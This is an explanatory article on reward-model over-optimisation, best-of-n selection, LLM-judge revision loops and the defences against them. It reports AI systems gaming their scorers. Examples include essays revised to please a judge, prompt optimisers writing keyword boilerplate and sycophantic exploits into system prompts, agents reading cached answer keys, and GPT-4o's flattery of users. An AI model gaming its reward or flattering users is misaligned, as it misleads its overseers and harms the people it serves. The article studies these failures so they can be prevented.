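If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates may get a more accurate score from the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

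The team used the ensembles to choose from up to 12,500 drafts per prompt, then measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With 12,500 drafts, the ensembles did about 30% better than single reward models on average. When the team flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, the advantage was up to about 75%. Simply averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation with the flipped labels, but the two more cautious ways of combining them didn't. The advantage would probably be smaller with 16 drafts, since much of it comes from avoiding losses at 12,500.

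An ensemble like this needs no new preference data, but it takes five training runs, and every draft has to be scored five times. The scores also have to be comparable. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points below the others', the lowest score always comes from that model and the other four have no influence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

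They also tested whether reward models make different mistakes. For each of three tasks, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet on summaries and assistant answers, two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 drafts more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining agreed more, including on their mistakes, so ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better. Few operators can afford to pretrain several language models, but they could combine existing reward models from different developers.

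Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. For example, all of them could overrate a long answer that didn't address the question. Systems trained on the ensembles' scores overused formulaic layouts, or wrote overly short summaries when rewarded for factual accuracy.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that larger ensembles remove independent errors but keep any shared bias. Suppose each scorer's errors are normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, and the system picks from 16 drafts. One scorer gives an expected gain of 1.25 standard deviations, and the average of five with independent errors gives 1.61. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, five scorers give 1.40 and an unlimited number would give only 1.44.

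An operator can also adjust the weight given to each scorer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reports that calibrating these weights reduced over-optimisation in mathematics and questions about images, without losing the benefits of selection.

### Average quality or win rate?

Whether best-of-n needs a remedy depends partly on the goal. Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal for average quality, while Sriraman and Block's more favourable result is for win rate, the chance that a returned answer beats an ordinary draft. Block co-wrote both papers, and their results don't contradict each other.

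Win rate and average quality can differ because a few very bad answers can lower the average a lot while barely changing the win rate. Suppose a system returns an answer 1 point better than an ordinary draft 95% of the time and an answer 40 points worse the other 5%. It wins 95% of comparisons, but its answers are 1.05 points worse on average. The proof that best-of-n is suboptimal for average quality relies on rare, large errors like these.

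Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because a numerical "true quality" score may have no clear meaning when all the evidence comes from comparisons. This preference is reasonable for questions of tone or style. For medical advice, an operator should care how bad the worst answers are, which win rate largely doesn't measure. When every answer is either right or wrong, maximizing win rate is equivalent to maximizing true quality.

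Best-of-n can still over-optimise for win rate. It makes any answer at most n times as likely, so it can multiply the scorer's rate of misordered pairs by at most n. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, Sriraman and Block's guarantee therefore allows a loss of

n × share of random pairs that the scorer puts in the wrong order

If the scorer misorders one pair in 1,000, the bound on the loss with 16 drafts is about 1.6 percentage points before those factors. But the best reward model in Frick and colleagues' tests misordered 31% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. At that rate, the bound exceeds 100% with only four drafts, so it guarantees nothing. The theory helps explain why best-of-n can work well, but it can't show that current reward models are accurate enough.

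The paper also proposes a variant that doesn't get worse as the number of drafts, n, grows. The system picks at random from a fixed top share of the drafts, such as the top sixteenth, which would be the ten highest-scoring of 160. The variant needs no labels or extra models, but the operator has to choose the share, which is as hard as choosing n. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when n doesn't have to grow.

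### Does harm appear at the n used in practice?

Many of these experiments used thousands of drafts, far more than the practical range of 4 to 128. Adding drafts still helped within that range on Chai, and well beyond it in the tests of speculative rejection.

The winner's curse, by contrast, appears at ordinary numbers of drafts. Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64, and reward models with different pretraining gave the winners significantly lower scores than the model used to pick them. The winning score is therefore a poor estimate of quality, though a random draft would not necessarily have been better.

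Picking the top-scoring of 4 to 16 drafts therefore seems unlikely to lower average quality when the reward model is capable and the prompts are familiar. The risk is greater with a weak reward model or unfamiliar prompts, where quality can fall from the second draft onwards, as it did for some of Khalaf and colleagues' proxies. Average quality can also rise while answers to some kinds of request get worse. If picking from 16 drafts improves nine answers in ten by half a point and makes the tenth a full point worse, the average still rises by 0.35 points.

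An operator can test whether picking from more samples improves answers by having people rate the results. For each of a few hundred real prompts, the system generates 64 drafts and records the first draft, along with the reward model's top-scoring draft among the first four, the first 16 and all 64. People then rate the recorded drafts without knowing how each was picked. This takes at most four ratings per prompt, and often fewer, because the same draft can be picked more than once. If the picks from 64 drafts are no better than those from 16, the operator should use 16. If the picks from four are worse than the first drafts, the operator shouldn't use the reward model to choose answers for those prompts.

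## What happens when a model sees its scores or was trained on them?

A small n offers some protection because best-of-n can only return what the generator would have written anyway. That protection disappears when the drafts already lean towards what the scorer rates highly. This can happen when an agent revises its work after receiving a score or critique, or when a developer has trained the generator on the same reward model that now checks its answers.

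Suppose one draft in 1,000 uses a phrase that the scorer overrates. Best-of-16 sampling will seldom produce such a draft, but a model told in a critique to use the phrase will probably include it in the next draft. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark for LLM judges at run time, likewise distinguishes reranking, which changes how often a system returns each draft, from critiques, which change the draft itself. Wahi (2026) adds in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a fixed n in best-of-n caps KL divergence but a limit on instruction length doesn't, because one added line can change a model's behaviour substantially.

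### Revising an answer to please a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a feedback loop on 23 college application essays. One language model served as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human annotators then rated every version with the same rubric. Each essay had three annotators, and none of them rated two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

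When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the original essays got similar scores from the judge and the annotators. The judge's scores then rose far above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Annotators saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but the annotators' scores were still rising at the end.

When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the annotators', so much of the inflation probably came from the conversation. The gap between the judge's and annotators' scores also became statistically insignificant when author and judge had access to different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that author and judge favor the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but that would have inflated the scores given without the conversation too. Scoring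 each draft in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy improvement, although accurate scores alone wouldn't have stopped the last revision from making the essays worse.

Later experiments use stronger models but mostly replace human ratings with automatic checks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what the judge could see. A model answered three kinds of task, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported faults, and the model revised its answers once. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct, according to automatic checks.

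| Feedback before the revision | Following instructions | Answering questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, no revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Verdict of the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For instruction following, the judge "without the relevant material" saw only the response, a tighter restriction than in most real systems. In a more realistic version, the judge also saw the user's request but not the formatting requirements, as if these were in a hidden system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

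On instruction following, when the model revised its answers using feedback from the judge that saw only the response, it fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. With a plain instruction to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons. Over three rounds on a smaller set of answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. A revision loop can therefore make answers worse even if the model never exploits a weakness in the scorer.

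In the test closest to showing an agent its reward, the model saw only a score from 1 to 5. Performance rose by 3.6 points, compared with 5.9 when the model was simply told to revise and 7.4 when it was given an exact list of failures. The judge had given the top mark to 192 of 298 responses, so the score usually gave no hint of what to fix. These differences come from one small set and may not hold elsewhere.

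Good feedback can help a lot. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and had the relevant material, revision improved results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points. The mid-run critics that helped weak coding agents also had the task description.

### Writing the judge's preferences into a prompt

Some loops revise a system's standing instructions instead of a single answer, so any exploit they find affects every later user. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in a system that identifies and explains defects. One of its judges gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the prompt optimiser made every explanation start with boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations passing this judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

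*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studied this in controlled experiments with deliberately flawed rewards. A strong language model read a smaller model's answers and their rewards, then rewrote the smaller model's system prompt to earn higher rewards. In one setting, modelled on training from user feedback, simulated users asked whether a delusional belief was true. Agreeing earned a higher reward if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI, and answering honestly earned more otherwise. In another, the model had to criticise its own solution to a word puzzle, and could earn more by leaving out the flaws.

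Optimisation generally raised the flawed reward and lowered true quality. When another language model deleted the passages that described the exploit, the flawed reward fell and true quality rose. The instructions for these runs explicitly encouraged the search for exploits, so the results don't show how often such a loop would find one by accident. Language models also judged the open-ended answers. Two people checked samples of the automatic labels for whether an answer used the exploit and whether the text described it. They agreed with the labels 88% of the time but didn't rate overall quality.

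### When the generator has already learned from the checker

Training a generator on a reward model removes many of the mistakes the reward model can detect, so the reward model is less useful for catching the mistakes that remain.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 400 are bad. In 300 of the bad answers, the scorer detects the fault and always gives a lower score than it gives any good answer. In the other 100, it misses the fault, and the scores are distributed exactly like those of good answers. A good answer then outscores a detectably bad one every time and an undetectably bad one half the time:

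AUC = (300 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 400 = 0.88

Training on these scores turns 280 of the detectably bad answers into good ones and leaves the undetectable faults alone:

AUC = (20 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 120 = 0.58

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 600 | 880 |
| Bad answers, fault detectable | 300 | 20 |
| Bad answers, fault undetectable | 100 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.58 |
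| Bad answers that the best cut-off blocks | 75% | 17% |
| Released answers that are bad | 14% | 10% |

Users get better answers than before, but the unchanged scorer has become almost useless as a checker. An operator who relied on its AUC from before training would expect it to block 75% of bad answers, but it now blocks 17%.

Training can also make the faults that a scorer rewards more common, as it did with the affectionate goodbyes of Meta's assistant. If bad answers that the scorer can't detect outscore good ones 70% of the time, and training doubles their number to 200, the AUC falls to (20 × 1 + 200 × 0.3) / 220, or 0.36, where the 20 are detectable bad answers that always score below good ones. That is worse than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5.

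### Why more of the old data doesn't help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a reward model becomes less accurate as its generator changes. No reward model can represent people's preferences perfectly, so fitting one means accepting some errors to avoid others. The best compromise for the old generator's answers is generally not the best for the new one's. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because even unlimited data from the old generator wouldn't produce the best reward model for the new one.

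As an extreme case, suppose a scorer can only learn whether longer answers are better or worse. The generator at first writes mostly 100-word answers, and people usually prefer the longer of two, so the scorer learns that longer is better. After training, the generator writes 500-word answers, and people now prefer the shorter one. A million more comparisons of 100-word answers would not correct the scorer, because people would still usually prefer the longer answer in those comparisons.

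The remedy is to count each old comparison according to how typical its answers are of the new generator. For a pair of answers A and B, the importance weight is

weight = (new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

If the new generator is twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times in the reward model's loss. In the length example, the few old comparisons between long answers would count much more, and the reward model could learn the right rule without any new labels.

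Ackermann and colleagues alternated between training the generator and retraining the reward model with these weights. The table shows how often the generator's answers beat reference answers after two retrainings.

| Generator and task | Judge of quality | Standard training | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | Gold reward model | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | Gold reward model | 80.5% | 89.6% |
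| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | Gold reward model | 66.1% | 69.5% |
| Pythia 1B, summaries | GPT-4.1 nano | 57.0% | 70.4% |

The gains are large for summaries, but the weights explain only part of them. After each retraining, the team also measured the generator's KL divergence from its latest version instead of the original, which let it move further. In a single run with Pythia, standard training reached 59.6%, changing only the reference point reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore needed no new reward model. The team also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. The theory applies to unflattened weights, so these results are better evidence for the overall procedure than for its central idea.

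The method improves training, but the paper doesn't test the retrained reward model as a run-time checker. An operator could use it that way if both generators' probabilities for the old answers are available. But reweighting can't supply evidence about kinds of answer that the old generator almost never wrote. The paper's error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight is 10, an operator would typically need about 100 times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee as without weighting. A few hundred fresh human labels on the new generator's answers may be more useful than reweighting.

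### A judge that stayed honest

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, in which a judge's average reward stayed slightly below the generator's true accuracy throughout training. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. The team calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze it and used it to train the much smaller generator.

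Over the 25,600 answers that the generator wrote during training, the judge's AUC was 0.956. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual rates was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary LLM judge built on the same base model. The generator's accuracy on a separate test, MATH500, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% after training on random rewards. If the generator had mainly learned to fool the judge, its accuracy wouldn't have risen about as much as it did with the answer key.

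This shows that a learned scorer can keep working after a generator starts training on it. But the test was milder than the worked example, where training removed 70% of the bad answers. Here, errors on MATH500 fell by only about a sixth, which left plenty of faults that the judge could still detect. The AUC also pools all 100 training steps, so it wouldn't reveal a decline towards the end.

The judge was less reliable on hard problems, where it was overconfident. In a second run, limited to problems the generator usually failed, it gave an average probability of 28% when only 17% of answers were correct. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the generator didn't appear to be exploiting it. The judge had a similar weakness on other models' answers outside mathematics. When it gave a probability above 90%, it was right 94% of the time on a broad set of academic questions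 but only 74% of the time on code.

These results should extend best to tasks where the scorer can determine the correct answer, such as arithmetic or extracting a date from a document. A much larger judge can often solve a problem that the generator got wrong, so its verdict depends on more than how convincing the answer looks. With advice, tone or companionship, there is usually no problem to solve, so the scorer has to predict what people will like, and a generator can learn to produce answers that only appear to be what people will like. The researchers could also check all 25,600 answers against an answer key at almost no cost, while the operator of a chat assistant would need people to check them.

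### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The GPT-4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't shown how much the ratings reward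 contributed to the sycophancy.

Before the update's release, offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn the same kind of feedback, so a good result was weak evidence that the model served people better. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their judgement was the most independent evidence available, but OpenAI released the model because users in the trial seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said that concerns about behaviour could in future block a release even when the metrics look good.

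OpenAI's case concerns training and release decisions, and its account doesn't describe a reward model choosing answers for each user. But a run-time scorer trained on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have given the flattery high scores too.

### Which defences work

The most direct remedy is to check answers with a separate scorer. In the worked example, suppose a second scorer detects all 20 of the remaining detectable faults and half of the 100 that the training scorer misses. Its AUC would be 0.79 instead of 0.58, and it could cut the share of released answers that are bad from 10% to 5%. A different name or prompt doesn't make a scorer independent, since reward models that share pretraining tend to share mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tried acting only on faults that appeared in both of two differently formatted reports from the same judge. After three rounds,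 this did no better than telling the model to revise without any report.

A separate scorer also loses its independence if developers optimise against it. If they try 20 prompts and release the one the scorer rates highest, they are running best-of-20 selection on its scores. To keep an independent check, they need some evidence, such as a set of human ratings, that they never use to decide what to change.

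Hiding the score from the agent loses little, because a bare score guided revision poorly. The system can still pass on specific, checkable failures, such as a missed word limit or a failing test. It also has to keep scores out of any files the agent can access, because the agent may find there what its instructions omit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which agents worked in folders that also held cached results from previous evaluations, and some agents read the answer key. Hiding the score from the agent also doesn't help if an automatic optimiser sees the scores and rewrites the agent's prompt.

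Capping the number of revision rounds limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In Kumar and colleagues' three-round test, most of the harm from revising with a judge that lacked the relevant material came in the first round. With a judge that had the material, the three rounds brought gains of 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points, so the third was hardly worth running. One or two rounds seem a sensible default. The system should also keep the original answer and replace it only if the revision does better on an independent check.

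Human audits are the most expensive defence and the only one that can find faults every automatic scorer misses. In the worked example, reviewers who checked 200 of the trained generator's released answers would find about 20 bad ones, nearly all with faults that its scorer can't detect. The sample has to be fresh. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

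People can audit prompts as well as answers. Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts that often led to exploitation usually described the exploit in plain language, while the exploit appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. A reviewer can also delete a bad instruction from a prompt in minutes, whereas removing a learned behavior from a model's weights usually requires more training.
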